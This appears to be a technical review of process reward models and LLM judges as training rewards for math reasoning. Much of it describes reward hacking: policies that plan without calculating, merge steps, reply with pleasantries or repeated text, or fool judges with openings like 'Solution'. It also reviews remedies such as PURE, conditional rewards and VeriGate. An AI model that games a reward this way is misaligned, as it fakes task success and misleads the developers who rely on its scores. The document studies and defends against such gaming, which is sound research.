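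The team also argues that optimising for best-of-N produces PRMs that grade answers instead of reasoning. As evidence, they counted how often a PRM gives its lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the final answer. This happened in 42 to 55 percent of responses for four publicly available PRMs, and in about 18 percent for the team's own two.

This evidence is weaker. The original Math-Shepherd PRM gave its lowest score to the last step in 44.5 percent of responses, but a PRM that the Qwen team trained on the Math-Shepherd data did so in only 9.8 percent, so the labels alone can't explain the drift. The team also didn't compare PRMs trained with and without best-of-N as the goal. A low final score can also be right, because a scorer that judges whether everything so far is correct should keep giving low scores after an early mistake.

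Best-of-N is still a useful measure if a developer only wants correct answers. To test the reasoning too, a benchmark needs labels for it. *PRIME* (2026), for example, counts a solution as valid only if experts find both the reasoning sound and the answer correct.

### Repairing labels instead of discarding them

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* describes a two-stage method that keeps doubtful responses and tries to correct their labels. The researchers began with 128,000 solutions, containing about a million steps in total, and eight rollouts per step.

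The first stage deals with wrong steps that rollouts repair. A 7-billion-parameter judge checks whether each successful rollout explicitly corrects the step under test. A rollout that does so counts as a failure for that step. In the example of adding the numbers from 1 to 100, three rollouts repaired the false count of pairs. If the judge detects all three corrections, the hard label changes from 1 to 0. Spotting a correction is easier than checking the mathematics, which may be why a 14-billion-parameter judge did little better.

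This stage can't help when every rollout from a correct step fails, because there is no successful rollout to inspect. It also misses the invalid cancellation in the chess problem, because the resulting value is right and there is nothing for the rollouts to correct.

In the second stage, the researchers train a PRM on the corrected labels and use it to rescore the same steps. If a score differs from the label by more than a threshold δ, the score replaces the label. For instance, a step with label 0 and score 0.85 gets the new label 0.85. They then retrain the PRM and repeat, for three rounds in all, lowering δ from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1.

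| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts only | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After the first stage | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After both stages | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The 27-point gain in F1 is large, but it starts from a low base. The Qwen team's PRM scored 40.1 when trained on unfiltered rollout labels, with nearly seven times as many samples. Best-of-8 accuracy ended up level with majority voting, at 75.8 percent.

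Two solutions in the paper illustrate the change. In one, the policy claims that 481 is prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The PRM trained on plain rollout labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final PRM gave it 35.8. In the other, the policy correctly converts a number from base 3. The score for that step rose from 40.3 to 89.1.

The second stage relies on the PRM being right more often than the labels it overrules. About three labels in ten were still wrong after the first stage, although the researchers justify the second by saying that few wrong labels remain. Measured against human labels from PRM800K, accuracy rose from 61–67 percent, depending on which model wrote the rollouts, to 67–69 percent with the 7-billion-parameter judge. The method can still work if the errors are scattered, because the PRM then learns the majority pattern and overrules the exceptions. If the errors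 are systematic, the PRM learns them too, and the second stage leaves them uncorrected because its scores match the wrong labels.

The final PRM's F1 remained well below the 73.5 of the Qwen team's filtered PRM. The researchers attribute the gap to their smaller dataset. F1 did rise steadily as they increased the data from 16,000 to 128,000 solutions, but they didn't test larger amounts. They also didn't use the PRM to train a policy.

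### What the scores respond to

A PRM can match most of its labels without checking the reasoning, if some simpler property of the text predicts them. Researchers look for such shortcuts by editing a solution or its problem and measuring how much the PRM's score changes.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that, of the edits they tried, deleting the problem changed the scores of a small PRM from the Skywork series least. Pairing a solution with a different problem changed them more, and altering the numbers in the problem changed them most. Deleting the problem also barely lowered accuracy when the PRM was used to choose among 16 responses, from 66.5 to 66.1 percent, compared with 64.4 percent without selection.

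Xu and colleagues conclude from this that PRMs check consistency more than they understand the problem. The deletion test alone doesn't prove this, because solutions usually repeat the facts they use, and even a careful human grader could often assess one without seeing the problem. The large effect of altered numbers is better evidence, since it shows the PRM compares the solution with the problem when it has both.

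In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) repeated several of these edits on two larger PRMs, each with 7 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o edit problems and solutions from ProcessBench, then used automatic checks and some manual review to confirm that each edit did what they intended. The Qwen team's PRM scores correctness, so they used its lowest step score. The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of success, so they used its last score. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

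| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Delete the problem | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Swap in an unrelated problem | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the problem | −0.85 | −0.45 |

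The first four edits preserve the meaning, and neither PRM's scores change much. This is encouraging because wordiness is a known bias of other reward models. Results on the remaining edits are mixed. The Qwen PRM's score often stays high when the solution is for an unrelated problem, and the Skywork PRM's score often stays high after an unfounded assumption.

Tiwari and colleagues also write that the Skywork PRM "reliably" penalises swapped problems, with most scores falling by about 0.8. But their table lists an average fall of only 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15 percent of scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. In the same table, the Qwen PRM penalises swapped problems more heavily than the Skywork PRM.

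The researchers conclude from these results and their later tests that current PRMs are "fluency detectors" and do not verify reasoning, but the table doesn't support this for the Qwen PRM. Its score falls by 0.85 when the numbers in the problem are changed, even though the solution stays exactly as fluent. The score also falls by an average of 0.78 after an inserted assumption, which is usually a well-written sentence. In that test, the researchers report that many scores dropped by almost 1 while others barely moved, so the average would fit roughly four detections for every miss.

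The description fits the Skywork PRM better, but the test isn't entirely fair. One of the inserted sentences assumes that a and b are both greater than 20, and the original calculation then continues. If the calculation never uses the assumption, the final answer is still right, so a model that estimates the chance of success should lower its score little, if at all. That explanation doesn't apply to swapped problems, where the answer is almost certain to be wrong.

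"Consistency" describes the evidence better than "fluency". For both PRMs, as in the earlier study, changing a few numbers lowers the score more than replacing the whole problem, although a grader that followed the reasoning would reject the solution in either case. A grader that checks for contradictions would find a clear one when the problem gives 8 miles and the solution uses 3, but might find none when the problem is about rope and the solution is about walking to work.

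All of these edits start from complete solutions that were not optimized for PRM scores. Tiwari and colleagues tested the effect of optimization separately, by training policies with PRM scores as the reward.

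## How a policy exploits a process reward model

When a PRM chooses among eight responses, a flaw in its scoring matters only if one of the eight benefits from it. The flaw is more likely to matter in reinforcement learning, which samples many more responses. Suppose a policy writes a worthless but high-scoring response once in 10,000 attempts. With best-of-8 selection, such a response appears on 0.08 percent of problems. In a training run with 512 responses per update, one appears about every 20 updates, and training on each one makes similar responses more likely in later batches.

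The KL penalty slows this down but may not stop it. For the objective reward − β × KL, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the reference model) × e^(reward/β).

If a worthless response scores 0.98 and a correct solution scores 0.60, the odds of producing the worthless response rather than the correct one rise by a factor of e^(0.38/β). This factor is about 45 when β is 0.1. When β is 0.001, a common setting, the factor is e^380, and the penalty offers almost no protection in the long run.

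*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a stricter definition of reward hacking, in which the share of responses that the scorer accepts rises while the share that are correct falls. If the scorer accepts a share p of responses and a share q of those are wrong, the correct share is p(1 − q). If a policy goes from p = 0.4 and q = 0.5 to p = 0.9 and q = 0.9, its acceptance rate more than doubles while its correct share drops from 20 percent to 9 percent. Whether correctness falls depends largely on how common the exploits are at the start. In the paper's experiment, correctness fell throughout the recorded training when q began at 0.5, but rose throughout when q began at 0.1.

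### Summed and minimum rewards

The way the training algorithm combines step scores affects which exploit yields the most reward. Suppose a PRM gives these scores to three responses to the same problem.

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution in two steps | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Six empty steps | 0.6 each | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| One harmless opening sentence | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

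Summing the rewards favours the six empty steps, because each extra step adds 0.6 even if it contributes nothing. Taking the minimum removes the benefit of padding but favours the opening sentence. The product also favours the opening sentence, which scores 0.98, compared with 0.36 for the correct solution.

A policy can exploit a PRM even when the PRM's scores are accurate. The opening sentence, "Let's work through this carefully", contains no mistake, so a PRM that judges correctness should score it near 1. But a response can consist entirely of correct steps without solving the problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that PRMs are prone to hacking because their rewards are noisy, possibly for lack of step labels. Noise may explain why an empty step gets a score of 0.6, but better labels wouldn't lower the opening sentence's score.

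Cheng and colleagues blame the sum for most of the hacking they saw. Their method, PURE, gives step t the return

G_t = min(r_t, ..., r_n)

for every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one. Later steps get a return of 0 because they can't affect the minimum. The idea comes from best-of-N selection, where developers often rank solutions by their worst step.

PURE implements this by changing the scores and leaving the rest of the training code alone. It multiplies each score by a softmax weight:

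r*_i = r_i × e^(−r_i/T) / Σ_j e^(−r_j/T).

The weights add up to 1, and the lowest score gets the largest weight. As the temperature T approaches 0, the worst step keeps its whole score and every other step's score becomes 0. The sum of the weighted scores from step t onwards is then the return above. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1, which did better than 0.01 or 1 in a short comparison.

Their PRM can give bad steps negative scores. On a scale from −1 to 1, the chess solution's scores of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90 become 0.90, −0.80 and 0.80. Summing gives returns of 0.90, 0 and 0.80, so the invalid cancellation isn't penalised at all before the baseline comes in. PURE gives almost exactly −0.80, −0.80 and 0. It penalises the sound first step as well, on the grounds that this step led to the bad one. (The rescaling doesn't rescue the correct solution in the table above. The six empty steps still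 have the largest sum and the opening sentence the largest minimum.)

A nine-step response from one of their training runs shows the same contrast. The first three steps describe a plan for rotating a complex number, and the other six carry it out with some mistakes. When the rewards are summed, the planning steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps have negative returns, even though some are correct. Updating on these returns trains the policy to plan and avoid calculating. With the softmax weighting, all nine returns lie between −0.05 and −0.32, and the first wrong step has the lowest.

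Using the minimum step score as the reward stops a policy from offsetting a wrong step with several high-scoring ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, makes this point. But the minimum doesn't help when a policy writes only a harmless sentence, because there is no wrong step to offset.

### What happened in PURE's training runs

Cheng and colleagues began with a PRM that was good at selecting correct responses. They trained it on the human labels in PRM800K, and it scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the best PRM in the benchmark's original results. When it selected one of 1,024 responses to each MATH problem, 62.6 percent of its selections were correct, compared with 57.4 percent for the most common answer.

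Three Qwen2.5 policies were then trained with the PRM on about 8,000 MATH problems, using 64 problems and 8 responses per problem in each update and a KL coefficient of 0.001. With summed rewards, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed by update 25. By update 80, its average benchmark score was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. Adding known answers for some problems didn't prevent the collapse.

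The minimum form worked much better at first. It reached the same accuracy on the MATH-500 test as training on known answers, in about 30 percent of the updates. But at about update 270, the PRM's reward rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of hacking in every run that used only the PRM, and concluded that the minimum form delays hacking but doesn't prevent it.

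Their best results came from adding a verifiable reward on a randomly chosen 10 percent of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Policy | Before training | PRM only | Known answers only | PRM, plus known answers for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

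Most of the combined reward's 5-point lead over known answers alone (53.3 against 48.3 percent) comes from one small test. On AMC23, which has 40 problems, the policy trained with the combined reward scored 82.5 percent and the one trained with known answers alone scored 60. That difference of nine problems accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points. On the other four tests, the averages are 46.0 and 45.3 percent. The combined reward also led on the other two policies, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, which is better evidence for combining the rewards.

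The scores also come from each run's best saved checkpoint, so a later collapse doesn't lower them. A developer can pick the best checkpoint too and stop before the collapse, but this requires some problems with known answers.

A policy can start hacking well before 270 updates. Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE's code with a different PRM, trained on PRM800K labels, and the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy hacked it in under 50 updates. The policy also hacked the PRM in some of their runs that had known answers for 10 percent of the problems. *SimHack* (2026) found that when hacking begins depends on the order of the training problems, the number of responses per problem and the learning rate, even with the same starting policy. A policy that hacks more before training can also take longer to reach the point where hacking dominates.

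A rough calculation shows why 10 percent may or may not be enough. Let k be the share of problems with known answers, s the policy's success rate when it makes a real attempt, and g the amount by which the PRM scores an empty reply above that attempt. The policy can't tell which problems have known answers, so a real attempt earns more on average only if

k × s > g.

With k = 0.1 and s = 0.7, known answers remove the incentive to give an empty reply only if the PRM favours that reply by no more than 0.07. In the invented example, the PRM favours the opening sentence by 0.38 when the reward is the minimum step score, so known answers for 10 percent of problems wouldn't be enough. Known answers help most when the PRM already gives sound solutions close to the maximum score.

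### Three failures and their causes

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their policies gained reward without solving problems.

The first exploit was to plan without solving. Asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, one policy wrote seven numbered steps about which trigonometric identities to apply, ending with an instruction to add up the results, and never calculated anything. The PRM scored planning steps higher than solution steps, probably because a plan contains less that can be wrong. Summing the credit across steps widened the difference.

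The second exploit was to put the whole solution into one step. The PRM's software starts a new step at each blank line, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. In one such solution, the policy placed an isosceles triangle at the wrong coordinates and gave the length of a median as √545 instead of 30.

In an early version of PURE, the policy gained by merging its steps even when the PRM's total score didn't change. The cause was the baseline, which subtracted the other responses' average reward per step from every step. Suppose two responses each have weighted scores that add up to 0.5, and the average to subtract is 0.1 per step. The advantage at the start of a ten-step response is 0.5 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.5. For a one-step response it is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Computing the baseline per token, and dividing by the maximum response length instead of the actual one, removed this bias.

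The third failure was the most common when the PRM supplied the only reward. The policy learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. This is the opening-sentence exploit from the invented example, and it caused the collapse at about update 270. The PRM scores a response from left to right, so its score for a pleasantry can't depend on whether a solution follows. The same pleasantry could be a harmless start to a full solution.

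Adding such replies to the training data as negative examples would help only partly. An ordinary opening sentence would be labelled 1 when a good solution follows and 0 when nothing does, although the PRM's input is the same in both cases. Training would therefore push the sentence's score towards the average of those labels. The developer would have to either mark the end of the response in the PRM's input or withhold all reward from responses without a final answer.

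*ScalePRM* takes the second route and also uses a PRM that reads the complete solution before giving its verdict. The reward is 0 unless the response contains exactly one marked answer and nothing after it. With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 47.4 percent on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9 percent for one trained on known answers. The successful version used one verdict for the whole response, so the policy didn't get a separate reward for each step. A format rule also can't stop a policy from guessing an answer in the right format, so preventing guesses depends on the PRM's verdict.

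Known answers don't prevent every collapse either. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards while keeping known answers for 10 percent of the problems. At update 361, some long and highly repetitive responses began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed by update 365. The checker rewarded these responses because their answers were correct. The PRM, whose training data contained no such text, didn't detect the problem.

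Cheng and colleagues tried giving these responses a verifiable reward of 0 whenever a program found long repeated passages. This didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in slightly different words that the program missed.

### High reward with almost no right answers

Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy on PRM scores alone to see whether ordinary reinforcement learning would find the weaknesses that their edited solutions had suggested. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. One run used the last-step score from a small Skywork PRM as the reward, and the other used the lowest step score from the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM.

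With the Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never went above 3 to 4 percent because the policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to 0, as every response became "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Two teams with different PRMs therefore saw nearly the same exploit under the minimum.

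Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the Skywork reward depended on style by rewording the trained policy's responses to 2025 AIME problems, without changing the mathematics, and scoring the reworded versions.

| Responses | Average Skywork reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered the reward to 0.472, which erased 43 percent of that gain.

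The 43 percent figure is approximate and applies only to the Skywork run. The comparison doesn't include reworded responses from the untrained policy, so part of the loss could be a general effect of rewording. In the same team's static tests, rewording lowered a larger Skywork PRM's scores by 0.02 on average. Allowing for a drop of that size would reduce the figure to 38 percent.

Tiwari and colleagues call the other 57 percent the content component, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, because rewording also preserves features such as a large number of steps or an elaborate method that doesn't work. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so there is little sign that the policy had learned to solve them.

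The low accuracy is weaker evidence against the PRMs than it may seem, because most of the problems were too hard for the policy. AIME has 30 problems a year, so 3 to 4 percent is about one problem. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained the same model on easier problems with known answers, and it still got none of the 2024 AIME problems right. Even a perfect scorer would have had very few correct solutions to reward. The stricter definition of hacking also requires accuracy to fall, and here it was too low at the start to fall much.

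The runs show that a policy can get close to the maximum reward without being able to solve the problems. PURE's runs are better evidence of harm, since those policies were solving many of their problems before they began hacking the reward. Tiwari and colleagues' separate gradient-based tests suggest that PRMs vary widely in vulnerability, with the small Skywork model much easier to fool than either of two larger ones.

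### Conditional reward modelling

Some remedies change what the step scores mean. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose conditional reward modelling, which ties each step's reward to the probability that the whole solution succeeds. Let h(t) be the probability that step t makes a right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step did. The probability that the solution is still on track after step t is

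S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)),

and the reward for step t is

r_t = log(1 − h(t)).

The rewards of a complete response add up to log S(n), where n is its last step. Since every reward is zero or negative, extra steps cannot raise the total. Treating the scores in the invented example as values of 1 − h gives −1.02 for the correct solution and −3.06 for the six empty steps, so padding no longer earns a higher total than the correct solution. But the opening sentence alone gets −0.02, which is still the highest total of the three.

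The method can defend against such replies only through the scorer's training. Training raises S(n) for responses with a right answer and lowers it for responses with a wrong one, where it also teaches the scorer to locate the step at which the solution failed. A complete response that never reaches an answer should therefore get a low S(n), but only if the scorer can detect that the response has ended, and the formula includes nothing that indicates this.

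Zhang, Shan and colleagues also cite a theorem about potential-based reward shaping. Under this theorem, a developer can add rewards for progress, measured as the change in some quantity between steps, without changing which policy is best under the original reward. But when training uses no known answers, there is no original reward to preserve. The policy maximises the scorer's estimate of success, and the theorem does not guarantee that this estimate is right.

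The results, averaged over six mathematics tests, are nevertheless encouraging. The team trained its scorers on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, then used those scorers to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 problems.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% |
| PURE | 42.2% |
| Known answers only | 43.7% |
| PURE with known answers | 46.7% |
| Conditional rewards | 48.5% |
| Conditional rewards with known answers | 49.7% |

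With the ordinary PRM, the reward rose while accuracy fell and the responses filled with repeated text. One solution to a problem about an arithmetic sequence began sensibly, then repeated "Sum of the first 9 terms:" over and over before breaking down into fragments, similar to the six empty steps. With conditional rewards, training remained stable and accuracy kept improving for as long as the team recorded it.

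Two of the tests have only 30 problems each, so the averages are less precise than they look. On the 2024 AIME, conditional rewards scored 43.3 percent alone and 33.3 percent with known answers added, an unexpected drop of three problems. That test also accounts for nearly half of conditional rewards' lead over known answers alone.

The team also tested the effect of the logarithm separately. Using 1 − h as the reward without the log led to hacking, with very short responses, as did using the log of an ordinary PRM's scores. The second result is expected because negative rewards favour fewer steps, but the first is not, because summing positive rewards should favour more steps. The two variants also have identical scores on four of the six tests, which is unlikely for separately trained policies and may be a copying error. The experiment suggests that the details of the reward matter, but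 it doesn't establish why the team's version is stable. The method also still needs known answers for the rollout labels, though not for training the policy itself.

### Limiting when the scores count

Another approach, VeriGate, uses the PRM only when every sampled response to a problem is wrong, because the known answer then gives GRPO no signal. Agrawal and colleagues found that every response was wrong on 42 to 46 percent of MATH problems before training, depending on the policy. When some responses are right and others wrong, the known answer alone determines the reward.

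In the invented example, this rule correctly gives the two-step solution 1 and the other two responses 0. The update does not use the PRM's scores.

The table shows accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with different rewards. "PRM product" uses the product of the step scores as one reward for the whole response.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers only | 71.1% | 39.8% |
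| PRM product on every problem | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| PRM product only when all answers are wrong | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% |

Restricting the product to problems with no right answers was enough to prevent the collapse. VeriGate's other changes added a point or two. Its reported 20 percent average improvement over known answers is a mean of relative gains on six tests, and most of it comes from tests where both scores are low. In absolute terms, the average score rises from 24.8 to 27.8 percent. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the gain is about 1.6 points. With that policy, using the product on every problem worked almost as well as using known answers and caused no collapse. Susceptibility to hacking therefore depends on the policy as well as the PRM.

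VeriGate still sums future step scores, which looks risky after PURE's results. Agrawal and colleagues argue that VeriGate is harder to hack because it standardises the sums across all the responses to a problem. If a stylistic habit raises every sum by the same amount, the advantages don't change. But adding steps raises some sums more than others. Suppose a problem's only responses are a serious two-step attempt, six empty steps and a lone opening sentence, all wrong and scored as before. The sums from each step onwards are 1.2 and 0.6 for the attempt, 3.6 down to 0.6 for the empty steps, and 0.98 for the sentence, with an average of 1.71. The first four empty steps are above this average, and both steps of the serious attempt are below it.

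The restriction also means using the PRM where it is least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problems, where many correct solutions got low scores. Problems that the policy always gets wrong are likely to be among the harder ones.

A second PRM, Math-Shepherd, was used to check for hacking on a set of such problems. The policy trained on the product averaged 0.51 on the PRM used in its training but 0.03 on Math-Shepherd. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. A gap as large as the first is a useful warning that a policy has adapted to one scorer's peculiarities. The comparison is weaker evidence that VeriGate's policy reasons better, since both policies got under 2 percent of these problems right.

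A developer can also phase out the step rewards. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with rewards for both its steps and its final result. After update 30, the step reward continued to rise while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result, much like the policies that planned without solving. Reducing the step reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem and kept the early guidance.

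The researchers chose that window after seeing when the first run went wrong. *SimHack* found that the onset of hacking shifts with the learning rate and other settings, so a developer would probably have to find a new window for each training set-up. The method also needs a trustworthy outcome reward to take over from the PRM, so it can't be used for tasks where the PRM was meant to replace such a reward.

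### Renewing the PRM during training

Developers can also keep training the PRM as the policy changes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends updating the scorer on the policy's new responses, and Cheng and colleagues suggest the same for PURE. This is the most direct remedy for exploits that rely on text unfamiliar to the PRM, such as endless repetition, because the PRM can learn to score repetition low once labelled examples of it are in the training data.

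The new labels have to come from a source the policy hasn't already learned to exploit. If the same judge or the PRM itself supplies them, retraining on them can reinforce the mistake. The survey reports that purely self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable scorer and that outside human preferences are still necessary. It also reports a risk that the policy and the scorer settle into a new form of hacking that is harder to see. Some developers respond by searching for the policy's exploits and training the scorer against them, which protects against the exploits they find.

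Renewing the PRM every 100 updates could also be far too slow, because PURE's late collapse took about five updates. Developers would have to renew it almost continuously, or notice the problem and go back to an earlier checkpoint.

Final-answer accuracy on held-out problems can show when a policy starts writing empty replies, but it can miss a policy that reaches right answers through unsound steps that the PRM scores highly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) addresses this with tasks where a program can check both a decision and the reasons for it. It trains a 4-billion-parameter policy against seven deliberately weakened verifiers, one at a time, while the exact program scores every response in the background. This shows the gap between the training reward and the true score at every update. Ordinary mathematics problems have no such program, so developers who train on them have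 to estimate the gap from a sample of steps checked by people or a separate scorer.

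## How a policy exploits a judge model used as the reward

When a judge model's verdict is the reward, with no PRM in between, the policy can exploit any mistake the judge makes in grading its responses. In most experiments on this, the judge grades whole answers, so applying their results to step grading requires a separate argument.

### Empty answers that earn full reward

The simplest exploit is to write nothing of substance. Yulai Zhao, Haolin Liu and colleagues found it when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). They gave the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the question, the policy's response and a correct reference answer, and asked whether the response matched the reference. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and became openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge kept approving them even though they didn't match the reference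 answers. The policy's KL divergence also rose sharply, which would have warned a developer who was tracking it.

The team then gave ten responses with no content to a range of judges. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openings to an answer, including "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The table shows how often each judge approved them on questions from many subjects.

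| Judge | Average of the ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 26.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Omni-Judge and General-Verifier are models trained specifically for grading. This training helps on average but still leaves some strange failures. For example, General-Verifier accepted a single blank space as the answer to 66.8 percent of MATH problems.

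An exploit doesn't have to work every time. If the judge approves an opening on 70 percent of problems, using that opening earns more reward on average than a real attempt at any problem the policy solves less than 70 percent of the time.

The larger Qwen and Llama judges did worse than the smaller ones. A larger judge can more often solve the question itself, and it may approve a response because its own answer matches the reference, even though the response contains no answer. This is only a possible explanation, but it fits the team's finding that removing the question from the judge's prompt greatly reduced false approvals.

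Having the judge reason in writing, or taking a majority vote over several runs, did not reliably help and sometimes made things worse. For example, if each run independently approves an empty response with probability 0.7, a majority vote over five runs approves it with probability 0.84.

Training on counterexamples worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing grading dataset of 160,000 examples, had GPT-4o-mini write a reasoned answer to each, kept only the first sentence and labelled it as an incorrect answer. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the original and new examples combined. The 7-billion-parameter judge's approval rate for the ten responses rounded to zero on the multi-subject questions, and it still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers.

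The new examples account for only part of the improvement. A judge built on the same model and trained on only the original 160,000 examples already had an average rate of 0.1 percent on those questions. The new examples made a clearer difference on a second set of open-domain questions, where they cut approval of "Thought process:" from 10.9 to 2.0 percent. On that second set, the 32-billion-parameter version still approved blank spaces and punctuation about 4 to 5 percent of the time.

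### Which flaw the policy finds

Many of a judge's flaws never matter in training. For a flaw to be reinforced, the policy has to write the response and the judge has to approve it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore predict the first exploit from its exposure:

exposure = responses per update × share showing the pattern × share of those approved.

Suppose an update uses 256 responses. A pattern that appears in 2 percent of them and that the judge approves 60 percent of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that appears in 1 percent and that the judge approves 90 percent of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so the policy should exploit it later, even though it fools the judge at a higher rate.

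To test this, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems against seven judges. The policy almost never wrote contentless responses on its own (19 times in 174,760), so they planted 14 such patterns in its fine-tuning data at different rates. An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first was the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest approval rate came first in only six. Because the patterns were planted, these runs are better evidence of which exploit comes first than of how often hacking would begin unaided. Control runs without planted patterns showed no hacking within 300 updates.

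Every exploit took hold on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO's normalisation explains why. If the judge approves a share q of a group of eight responses, each approved response gets the advantage

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

If an empty reply is the only one of eight responses that the judge approves, its advantage is 2.47. If the judge approves six of the eight, including the empty reply, its advantage is 0.54. A false approval does the most damage on hard problems, where developers are most likely to want extra supervision.

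A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. Fine-tuning one model for grading raised its accuracy from 93.3 to 97.9 percent, but the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original model in only one. After fine-tuning, the judge approved an answer consisting of only an opening brace on 63 percent of problems, up from 13 percent.

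Newer judges vary in vulnerability. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially one of the 14 patterns, and xVerify, a half-billion-parameter model made for checking answers, accepted each on at most 0.4 percent of problems. But blocking known patterns one at a time is a weak defence. In each of four further runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one pattern, and the policy exploited another.

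### Judges that reason before they score

Reasoning makes a judge better at grading fixed examples. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether reasoning also makes a judge a better source of reward. They used general requests, such as writing an essay, whose answers no program can check.

The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the quality standard. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. The judges without reasoning, which had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give only a score. The main reasoning judges, which had 4 and 8 billion parameters, were trained first on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. Each judge provided the reward for training three different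 policies for up to 1,200 updates, while gpt-oss-120b scored them separately on held-out requests.

Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually earned the maximum reward of 9, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and let the scores peak higher, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. With the two main reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising along with the reward.

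The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed examples would not have predicted this. The table gives that agreement as 100 times Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance.

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' later scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, trained on its reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, trained on its reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Fell |
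| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written grading criteria | 89.7 | Fell |

Training against the smallest judge in the table produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly, while training against the judge with the best agreement did not. A judge trained to reason for about 43 tokens led to worse hacking than one that used 200, and judges that used nearly 1,000 gave the best results.

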